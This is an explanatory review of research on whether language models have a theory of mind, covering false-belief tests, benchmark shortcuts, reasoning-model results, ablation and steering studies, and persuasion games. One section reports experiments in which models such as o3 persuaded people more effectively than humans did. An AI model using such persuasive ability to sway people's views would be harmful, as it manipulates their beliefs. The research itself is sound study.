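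Ullman's stories are less useful now that they are public, because developers can train a model on the items it failed. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test.

### A flower in plain view

De Haan and colleagues gave recent models several public tests in addition to the Sally-Anne stories, and the models scored almost perfectly. In one test, the models had to explain why a character had said something untrue. They made no mistakes with lies, jokes or misunderstandings, and only a few with sarcasm and double bluffs. In one of the sarcasm stories, a boy spills flour all over the kitchen, and his father comes in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini raised sarcasm as a possibility but answered that the father had not noticed the mess.

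The researchers then wrote new stories with the kinds of alterations Ullman used, to reduce the risk of recall. They gave one point for a correct answer with a correct explanation and half a point for a nearly correct response. Almost every model failed on two of the stories.

| Model | Points on five altered stories (out of 10) | Points on the other two (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 |
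| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |

In one of the two difficult stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back not knowing it has been moved. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower as soon as he walks in. Claude listed the events correctly, called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. In the other story, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, where it is just as easy to see.

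Claude seems to have applied a memorized procedure without checking its conditions, as when a student runs Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph with a negative edge weight. The usual answer to a false-belief story is correct only if the character cannot see where the object is now.

De Haan and colleagues instead think that people solve the problem by picturing the room, where the flower is obvious. A model that works only with words has to infer from "on the suitcase" that the flower is visible, and then that Adu will see it.

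The models' successes partly support this explanation. In another altered story, Lin phones Adu to say that he is going to move the flower. All four models avoided the usual answer, which is wrong here too. They also did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, where the text states that people can see what is inside. So the models did not give the usual answer every time someone moved an object, but they failed when they had to work out what Adu could see.

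The two explanations are compatible, because a model that recognises a familiar kind of story may never work out what Adu can see. Adding a sentence that says he can see the whole room from the door would help to distinguish the explanations. A model that then answered correctly had probably failed to work out what he could see in the original story, while one that still chose the chest would be relying on the familiar answer.

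The question may also be misleading. Asking where Adu will "look for" the flower suggests that he must search for it, and saying that he doesn't know what happened suggests that his ignorance matters. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a written story to mention things for a reason, whereas someone watching a scene can ignore unimportant details. De Haan and colleagues did not test their stories on people, so we don't know how many would also answer "the chest".

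Scores on reworded Sally-Anne stories, which de Haan and colleagues take from earlier research, suggest more clearly that some models overuse the familiar answer. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered every question about false beliefs but only 36 per cent of those about true beliefs. For o3-mini at its highest effort setting, the figures were 99.5 and 28.5 per cent. A model that always answered as if the character had missed the move would show this pattern. The older GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 80.5 per cent on true beliefs and 38.5 per cent on false ones.

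### A rule that ignores other minds

A model can also exploit patterns that run through a set of stories. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found such a pattern when they trained a model on Hi-ToM, a collection of stories with nested beliefs. A fourth-order question asks what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. These questions should be the hardest, but the trained model answered more than 95 per cent of the third- and fourth-order questions correctly and only 89.5 per cent of the simpler ones.

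The researchers found a rule that explained this. It gives the object's location when the first person named in the question left the room, and ignores everyone else. The rule correctly answers 95 per cent of all the questions and 99 per cent of the third- and fourth-order ones.

It is easy to write a story for which the rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose Ben leaves while the beans are in a crate. Anne sees someone move them to an envelope, and then she leaves too. Anne thinks Ben believes the beans are in the crate, because she knows he left before the move, but the rule gives the envelope as the answer. Hi-ToM evidently contains few stories like this.

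Zhong and colleagues checked eight popular collections of theory-of-mind questions for shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules and counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured whether superficial features, such as an answer's length, predicted the correct answer. Four of the eight had serious shortcuts, mostly in questions about where someone thinks an object is. Questions about intentions were much less vulnerable.

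In the affected collections, the shortcuts scored over 10 per cent higher than GPT-4o without extra training. GPT-4o therefore can't have been using them consistently, or it would have scored as well. A high score is ambiguous if a shortcut could produce it, but that possibility doesn't show that a particular model used the shortcut.

Training on such stories can even lower a model's score on another theory-of-mind test. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, one of the affected collections, using examples with correct answers. Its score on ExploreToM rose from 62.0 to 95.8 per cent, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6 to 34.2 per cent. If the model had learned to keep track of beliefs, its Hi-ToM score should have risen too. Reinforcement learning on the same stories had almost the same result, so the cause seems to be the stories rather than the training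 method.

### Fruit and films

Someone who understands how beliefs and desires lead to actions should be able to apply that understanding in any setting. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this with two puzzles that have the same logic. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. He believes that each holds apples, oranges or both, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The task is to predict which container he will open.

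Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he dislikes one fruit, believes that the box holds only that fruit, and believes that the basket holds some of the other. These conditions hold in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so "the box" is the right answer about 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a formula that combined beliefs, desires and distance, so it was not just choosing the nearer container.

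The other puzzle replaces the fruit with action and romance films at a festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and Jason can only guess their genres. Every fruit question has an exact counterpart about films, so a model that uses one general principle should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions for the two puzzles correlated at only 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers described what Jason did and asked about his mental states, the correlation was 0.78 for his beliefs but 0.18 for his desires.

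GPT-4o's answers were not consistent within a single puzzle either. It might explain an action by saying that Jason wanted oranges, but fail to predict the same action when told that he wanted oranges.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o does not have a theory of mind, but they tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason before answering. They expected other models to behave similarly but did not check. They also did not give both puzzles to people, who might treat an 85-minute wait differently from a short walk. The correlations compare the probabilities GPT-4o gave to each answer, so they can be low when its answers match but its confidence differs.

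These results are evidence against a single general principle, but they do not suggest recall of particular answers. GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen all 243 versions of a newly invented fruit puzzle. It may instead have used many local rules, like those Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A model may also correctly report what someone believes but fail to use this information when it matters. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check each one. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would get half of the answers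 right.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50 per cent can't come from guessing. GPT-4o called the person's action unreasonable in about 85 per cent of the stories, apparently because it judged from the facts and ignored what the person could know. It made the same kind of mistake in a story where Emily hides a venomous snake in her toolbox. When asked to think step by step, it reasoned that her neighbour would keep a safe distance, although nothing in the story suggests that he knows about the snake.

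"Reasonable" is ambiguous, because buying mouldy food is a bad idea even if the buyer could not have known about the mould. This ambiguity may explain some of the lowest scores, but it doesn't explain the models' mistakes in predicting what people will do. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent than models across the three questions.

The models improved when the researchers reminded them of the answers they had given about what the person knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent for predicting actions and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent for judging them. GPT-4o improved less, reaching 82.8 per cent for predicting and 42.2 per cent for judging. The models could often use the information when reminded of it, but did not use it unprompted. When a tester asks whether Mary knows about the mould, the question is a cue that her knowledge matters.

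Familiar stories may also have helped. Three of the models were better at judging actions when the story was about something hidden in a container. Gu and colleagues suggest that these stories resemble a well-known test in which a tube of sweets turns out to hold something else.

Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to act on those predictions. If an opponent always plays rock in rock, paper, scissors, a player with only the literal ability can predict rock but does not reliably play paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of discrepancy the "knowing-doing gap". It reports that what models predict in words is often a poor guide to how they act, and that most tests measure only the literal ability.

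### Persuading a program and persuading a person

It often helps to know what a listener thinks when trying to persuade them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, devised a game in which a player tries to get a simple computer program to choose proposal A out of three. The program initially favours proposal C and is missing four facts. Learning a particular two would make it switch to A, but learning all four would make it choose B. It answers questions truthfully but gives no information unasked, and rhetoric does not affect it. The player therefore has to find out what information the program has and what its preferences are, and then reveal only the right facts.

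When the researchers displayed the program's knowledge and preferences, o1-preview won 78 per cent of its games and people won 22 per cent. When they hid this information, o1-preview won 18 per cent and people won 29 per cent. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with o3, a later reasoning model. o3 won 65 per cent of games with the information displayed and 6 per cent with the information hidden, which was no better than revealing facts at random.

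The models failed mainly because they revealed too many facts to the program and asked it too few questions. With the information hidden, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people revealed 2.5 and asked more questions. In a version of the game that made o1-preview choose at each turn between asking and revealing, it won 80 per cent of 20 games, so it could evidently use the answers once it had asked the questions.

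Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal understanding of minds while o3 relies on associations. They acknowledge that o3 might instead be poor at planning several steps ahead, or at dealing with a partner that reveals so little. The human results are also puzzling, since seeing the program's preferences did not help people. The researchers suspect many participants had trouble with the instructions.

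In another experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people who pretended to have assigned preferences. With this information hidden, o3 won 51 per cent of games and human persuaders won 34 per cent. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 games, so the difference could be due to chance, but o3's improvement from 6 to 51 per cent is too large to be explained that way. Human listeners may volunteer what they think, and they can be swayed by confident or well-written arguments. In a third experiment, the listeners kept their own opinions. o3 was again more persuasive than people, and the difference was statistically significant when it could see some of the listener's views.

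Moore and colleagues cite other experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's views on policy and conspiracy theories, and some in which models were more persuasive than humans.

The experiments with o3 show why a system this persuasive need not understand its listeners. A large stock of facts and good arguments may persuade most people, just as a poster can persuade passers-by without containing any information about them. Such a system would still reflect something about people in general, since it would have learned which arguments tend to work, but it would not need to represent what a particular listener believes.

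Researchers could test for this more specific ability by taking an argument that a model wrote for one person and showing it to another person with different views. If it persuades both equally well, adapting it made little difference. If it works much better on the first person, the model probably used information about that person, but it might only have matched the argument to features such as age or political party, without working out what the person believed.

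### Matching answers or modelling minds

Researchers disagree about these results partly because they disagree about what having a theory of mind means. Hu and colleagues describe three increasingly strong standards. The first requires a model's answers to match people's, the second requires its computation to match theirs, and the third also requires that computation to be a theory of how mental states cause actions. Most favourable studies test only the first standard, while most critics have one of the stronger two in mind, so both sides can be right.

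Hu and colleagues think researchers should study the computation behind theory of mind. A theory of mind can show up in countless ways, so testing each one would be like testing someone's multiplication on every pair of numbers.

Muchovej and colleagues count a model as having a theory of mind if it applies the same principles in every setting and uses them both to predict and to explain. The model does not have to resemble people, so its predictions can be strange. This standard seems fairer to language models, which could reason about minds in their own way. But it is also demanding, since even people's judgements about each other are not perfectly consistent.

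The philosopher Justin Tiehen argues that language models lack a theory of mind because they have no causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. If he is right, we would expect GPT-4o's inconsistent answers and o3's failure to ask questions. These failures do not prove his claim, because a system can have a model and fail to use it. The network trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan failed consistency tests even when its internal record of the taxi's position was correct. Similarly, GPT-4o might represent Jason's desires but lose track of them when the setting changes.

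Correct answers don't settle the question either. All four models in de Haan and colleagues' study correctly predicted where Adu would look after Lin's phone call, but a rule about phone calls would be enough to produce that answer. An internal record of what Adu believes would be more convincing evidence if it guided many different predictions about him. Hu and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Mohsen Jamali and colleagues found information about true and false beliefs in language models' internal activity. As with the board positions in Othello, finding this information does not by itself show that the models use it.

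## Whether reasoning and theory of mind are linked inside language models

A language model could use entirely separate mechanisms to track what Adu believes and to solve equations. The practical claim about entanglement is that this separation is unlikely in a system that learned both abilities from human text.

### The argument from human text

What people write depends partly on what they believe and on what they think their readers believe. A textbook author who expects readers to doubt a surprising theorem may add that it seems impossible at first. A mathematician writing for colleagues leaves out steps that they can fill in. A model can therefore predict text better if it represents these beliefs. Arguments and explanations are full of such choices, so a model that learns to predict them should learn about minds as well as reasoning.

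Entanglement also requires shared mechanisms. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, suggest that having to compress what it learns may lead a model to reuse the same mechanisms for different tasks. They add that nothing in a language model's design forces it to do so, and that text contains less direct information about mental states than about grammar. A model might also rely on rules about wording, such as that "this seems impossible" tends to follow a surprising claim. Two skills can also come from the same source without sharing anything else, in which case a model could lose one and keep the other.

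If reasoning and theory of mind are linked inside a language model, training it in mathematics should also improve its theory of mind, and vice versa. Disabling the parts it uses for theory of mind should damage its reasoning more than disabling equally many other parts. Steering that strengthens one ability should strengthen the other. None of these results would be conclusive, because both abilities depend on reading the text correctly, so anything that affects reading will affect both.

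### Reasoning models on theory-of-mind tests

Reasoning models are much better at mathematics and programming than the ordinary models they came from. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models are also better at theory of mind. They gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 three sets of questions. The Hi-ToM questions are about nested beliefs, the ToMATO questions are about the people in a conversation, and the ToMBench questions are about a wide range of mental states.

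| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

The ninth model, o4-mini, did worse than GPT-4o on Hi-ToM and ToMATO but slightly better on ToMBench. Overall, reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt a little on ToMATO and had mixed effects on Hi-ToM.

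Each Qwen3 model is a single network that can answer with or without a chain of thought, so comparing its two scores measures only whether writing out the reasoning helps, not the effect of training. The DeepSeek pair is a better test of training, because DeepSeek built both models on the same base and trained R1 much more heavily to reason. That training greatly improved R1's mathematics, but its theory-of-mind scores rose by 3.8 points on one collection and fell by 3.3 and 14.5 on the others. This is evidence against the simplest version of the training prediction.

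Gong and colleagues blame overlong reasoning for the losses. On Hi-ToM, R1's errors cluster in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. As the researchers raised o3's effort setting from lowest to highest, its score fell from 83.8 to 69.3 per cent. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent when they stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

The experiment's token limit may explain part of this. The researchers limited most responses to 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English), and a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit, however good its reasoning. Forcing the model to answer at 1,500 tokens would prevent it from running out of tokens first.

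Gong and colleagues also suggest that long reasoning works in mathematics because a solver can check each step, whereas there is little to check when reasoning about minds, so errors build up. This explanation doesn't fit Hi-ToM well. Its answers depend on who was in the room when an object moved, which a model can check against the story, yet R1 lost the most on this collection. Hi-ToM also allows the shortcut of ignoring most of the characters, so its scores are hard to interpret. The small losses on ToMATO, where an audit found no serious shortcuts, are better evidence that ordinary reasoning training does little for theory of mind.

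The answer options also lowered R1's score on Hi-ToM. When the researchers removed them, the score rose from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent, while that of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7 to 51.0. In the example they print, R1 looks for reasons to favour one of the listed options instead of following the story to its end. One Hi-ToM question lists 15 possible places, and going through them also lengthens the response.

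### Training on theory of mind itself

Reinforcement learning does help when the training problems are about minds. Zhong and colleagues, who had found the shortcut in Hi-ToM, trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM, a collection of stories that passed their audit. They trained one version to imitate correct answers and another to write out its reasoning, with a reward for a correct answer in the right format. They then tested both versions on two collections not used in training.

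| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Imitating correct answers | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

A version that learned by reinforcement but answered without writing out any steps reached only 78.7 per cent on OpenToM, so the written steps helped. The reasoning also carried over to harder questions. After training only on questions about what one person thinks, the model correctly answered 74.3 per cent of questions about what one person thinks another thinks, compared with 65.3 per cent for the version that learned by imitation.

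These results show that step-by-step reasoning helps models answer theory-of-mind questions. They do not show that reasoning draws on theory of mind, because Zhong and colleagues did not measure whether the trained model also got better at mathematics. Dependence in one direction is much weaker than entanglement, in which each ability depends on the other.

De Haan and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning makes models more robust when a familiar story changes. Their stories are short and usually change in a single detail, such as a phone call. A few sentences of reasoning can help a model take that detail into account before it answers. A question about four nested beliefs needs a longer chain, which leaves more room for mistakes and, in Gong and colleagues' experiment, could run into the length limit. Moderate reasoning helped there too, as asking DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B to think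 step by step raised their Hi-ToM scores by about 6 and 12 points. So all three studies are compatible with the view that written reasoning is a general tool that improves answers about minds when a model applies it to the right facts.

Picking out the right facts may be a separate skill. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps. The first is deciding whether other people's minds matter and how many levels of nested belief to consider. The second is working out what each person believes. At the first step, someone who never considers others' minds misses a deception, while someone who reads too much into a friendly partner's moves may suspect harm where there is none.

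Most benchmarks test only the inference, because a question such as "Where does Anne think Ben will look?" already makes it obvious that beliefs matter. When Wagner and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many levels of belief the questions in two benchmarks required, it was nearly always right. The remaining inference is largely a logic problem, so a model's scores could rise with its reasoning ability even if it never learned when to think about minds. The two abilities would then look more closely linked than they are. Failing to think about minds may also explain why some models predicted what Mary would do as if she knew the crisps were mouldy.

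### Disabling theory-of-mind units

To find the brain areas involved in theory of mind, neuroscientists compare people's brain activity during stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Tsvilodub and colleagues applied this method to 20 open language models. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia puts them in a drawer while he is out. The matching control story is about an outdated printed bus timetable. Other stories involve economic games, moral responsibility, and irony or deceit.

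The researchers compared the activity of each unit in a model on the two kinds of story, a unit being one of the numbers that a layer passes on. They then set to zero the units whose activity differed most, up to 1 per cent of the total. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activity had hardly differed.

The main question was whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68, but larger models did better at both, so the correlation is weak evidence of shared mechanisms. The ablation is more informative. Averaged over all models and sets of stories, disabling the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both abilities more than disabling the control units did.

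Little of this effect was specific to the units linked to theory of mind. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, theory of mind fell by 0.25 and pragmatics by 0.30, which were only 0.06 and 0.07 more than in the control. Roughly three quarters of the decline would therefore have occurred with units that had no apparent connection to theory of mind. The difference from the control appeared only with the stories about false beliefs and economic games. It did not appear with the stories about irony and deceit, which are closest to pragmatics, and Tsvilodub and colleagues find this puzzling.

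Scores on two tests of basic language ability did not clearly fall, which is evidence against general damage. But the estimates were too uncertain to show that pragmatics declined more than basic language ability.

Pragmatics is largely about other people's intentions, so even a firm link between it and theory of mind would not show whether reasoning is linked to theory of mind. The researchers ran only an exploratory check on reasoning, using some of the models. Disabling the theory-of-mind units reduced scores on entity tracking, or following where things are as a text describes changes, by about as much as scores on theory of mind. The effect on analogies was less consistent. The Sally-Anne story also requires entity tracking, because a reader has to know that the sandwich went from the table to the couch. The units that matter for both tasks may therefore track the sandwich's location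 rather than Sally's belief about it.

### Why general damage is weak evidence

An earlier study, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily an ablation can harm something more basic. The researchers estimated how much a small change in each of a model's parameters would increase its error on false-belief stories. They selected the most sensitive parameters, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary web text, and replaced the remaining selected parameters with an average value. Altering about 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters reduced Llama 3 8B's average theory-of-mind score from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 66.9 to 43.4. Random changes had no such effect. The researchers tried altering different proportions of each model's parameters and reported the one that most harmed theory of mind, which exaggerates the drop.

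The altered models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to positional encoding, the calculation that gives a model each token's position in the text. The same procedure did not lower the score of Jamba, a model without this kind of positional encoding.

A reader who loses track of word order can't tell whether Anne moved the sandwich before or after Sally left. One of the altered models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, shows what such a loss can look like. Its score rose from 87.5 to 96 per cent on stories in which a character reads a misleading label, but fell from 41 to 17 per cent when the container was open and the character could see inside. The model could still give the usual answer about a false belief but seems to have overlooked the detail that should have changed that answer.

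An ablation that harms both theory of mind and mathematics may do so only because both require careful reading. Tasks with many steps are especially sensitive because small errors add up, as they can in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model's reliability falls from 99 to 95 per cent per step, its accuracy on ten-step problems falls from about 90 to 60 per cent, whether the steps involve tracking a character's beliefs or adding fractions. The same damage would barely lower the score on a short grammar test, so a good score there doesn't rule this explanation out.

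A convincing test would include tasks that are as long and difficult as the false-belief stories but involve neither minds nor mathematics. If the ablation lowered the model's scores on theory of mind and mathematics but not on those tasks, general damage would be a poor explanation for the drop. Researchers should also run the reverse test, disabling the parts a model uses for mathematics and checking its false-belief answers.

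### Societies of thought

The most direct argument that reasoning has a social element comes from the text reasoning models write. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models do well because they simulate a discussion among several points of view. The paper draws on Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people.

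The researchers collected the written reasoning of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. They compared it with the reasoning of ordinary models from the same families, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark conversational behaviour in both. After allowing for length, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. R1 also showed more of this behaviour on harder problems.

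To find out whether the behaviour helps, Kim and colleagues steered a smaller model trained on R1's output. They strengthened a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation, and tested the model on 1,024 rounds of the number game Countdown. A player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and led to more self-questioning and shifts of perspective in its output. Steering in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

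Conversational features in general had a much smaller effect. Strengthening a random one improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational feature, so most of the gain seems to depend on this particular marker of surprise.

Kim and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters. They rewarded one of these, Qwen2.5-3B, only for correct answers and the right format on Countdown problems. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and it began to ask itself questions and disagree with itself. In another experiment, they first trained models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B reached 38 per cent accuracy with dialogues and 28 per cent with monologues. Llama 3.2 3B reached 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. The Qwen model trained on neither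 eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so the dialogues sped up its learning but were not essential.

A model can write in the form of a conversation without attributing beliefs to anyone. The researchers count any move to a different idea, assumption or approach as a shift of perspective, so "let's try subtracting first" would qualify, and they count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives. The arithmetic game Countdown has no characters whose beliefs could matter, and a model that notices its total is 28 instead of 32 is checking a number. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model compared its result with the target almost six more times per problem. But in their statistical model, checking, backtracking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain, so these checks can't fully explain it.

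Gemini also identified several distinct personalities in much of the reasoning, such as an inventive one and a sceptical checker. Kim and colleagues tested its judgement on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. This shows that Gemini can tell speakers apart when there are several, but not that a single model's text contains more than one speaker, because a change of tone there may only mark a change of method.

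A defender can reply that people write "wait" and "but what if" largely when they are arguing, with others or with themselves, so a model that checks its work in these words probably learned them from such text. This supports the claim that training on human arguments gives a model useful habits of reasoning, but it does not show whether a model that uses those habits also represents what anyone believes. Researchers could test this by disabling the model's theory-of-mind units while it plays Countdown. If strengthening the surprise feature still doubled its accuracy, the gain would not depend on those units.

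### Steering a model towards beliefs

The reverse experiment is to improve a model's theory of mind and see what happens to its reasoning. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, along a direction that separates right from wrong answers about what characters believe. In one story, a barista fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without the barista noticing. Steering raised accuracy on 1,000 false-belief stories from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent.

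Chulo and Joshi used probes for 45 mental activities to examine what had changed inside the model. Signs of perceiving emotions and generating hypotheses increased, while signs of questioning and of narrowing down to a single best answer decreased. They conclude that the model's success depended on emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning. If they are right, one of the two abilities can increase while the other decreases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are entangled.

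The experiment is too weak to establish this. Each question had two possible answers, and even the steered model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Before steering, the model chose the wrong answer about two times in three, perhaps because it answered from what was really in the jug. Steering may have weakened that tendency without helping the model track Noor's belief. It corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong.

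The probes were trained on short first-person stories that Gemma had written about activities such as questioning an assumption, so they may respond partly to the tone of such stories. Chulo and Joshi did not test whether the steered model had become worse at reasoning. Giving the model the same mathematics problems before and after steering would test this more directly than reading its activity with probes.

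### Claims about one's own mind

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found that a model's claims about its own mind do not vary with its ability to understand others. The two might be expected to vary together, because attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind. The researchers compared the answers of three models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, with and without the influence of safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious or to have feelings.

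Without it, the models attributed significantly more agency, consciousness, sentience and personhood to themselves, and were more likely to say they had a soul. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 points, none of them statistically significant. The 4.2-point drop, on Hi-ToM, was close to significant, so the study can't rule out a modest effect. Inside Llama 3 8B, the researchers also found that training had turned the direction for attributing minds to non-human things against the direction for safety, but had hardly changed the relation between safety and theory of mind.

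Abilities and tendencies that seem closely related in people can therefore vary independently in a language model, and a model that denies having a mind may predict Sally's behaviour just as well as one that claims to have a soul. The result tells us less about Carruthers's view that people know their own thoughts by the same means as they know other people's, because that view is about particular thoughts and these questions were about whether the model has a mind at all. A closer test of his view would ask a model which step of its own proof it is least sure of, and check whether steering that changes its accuracy about other people's beliefs also changes its accuracy about its own mistakes.
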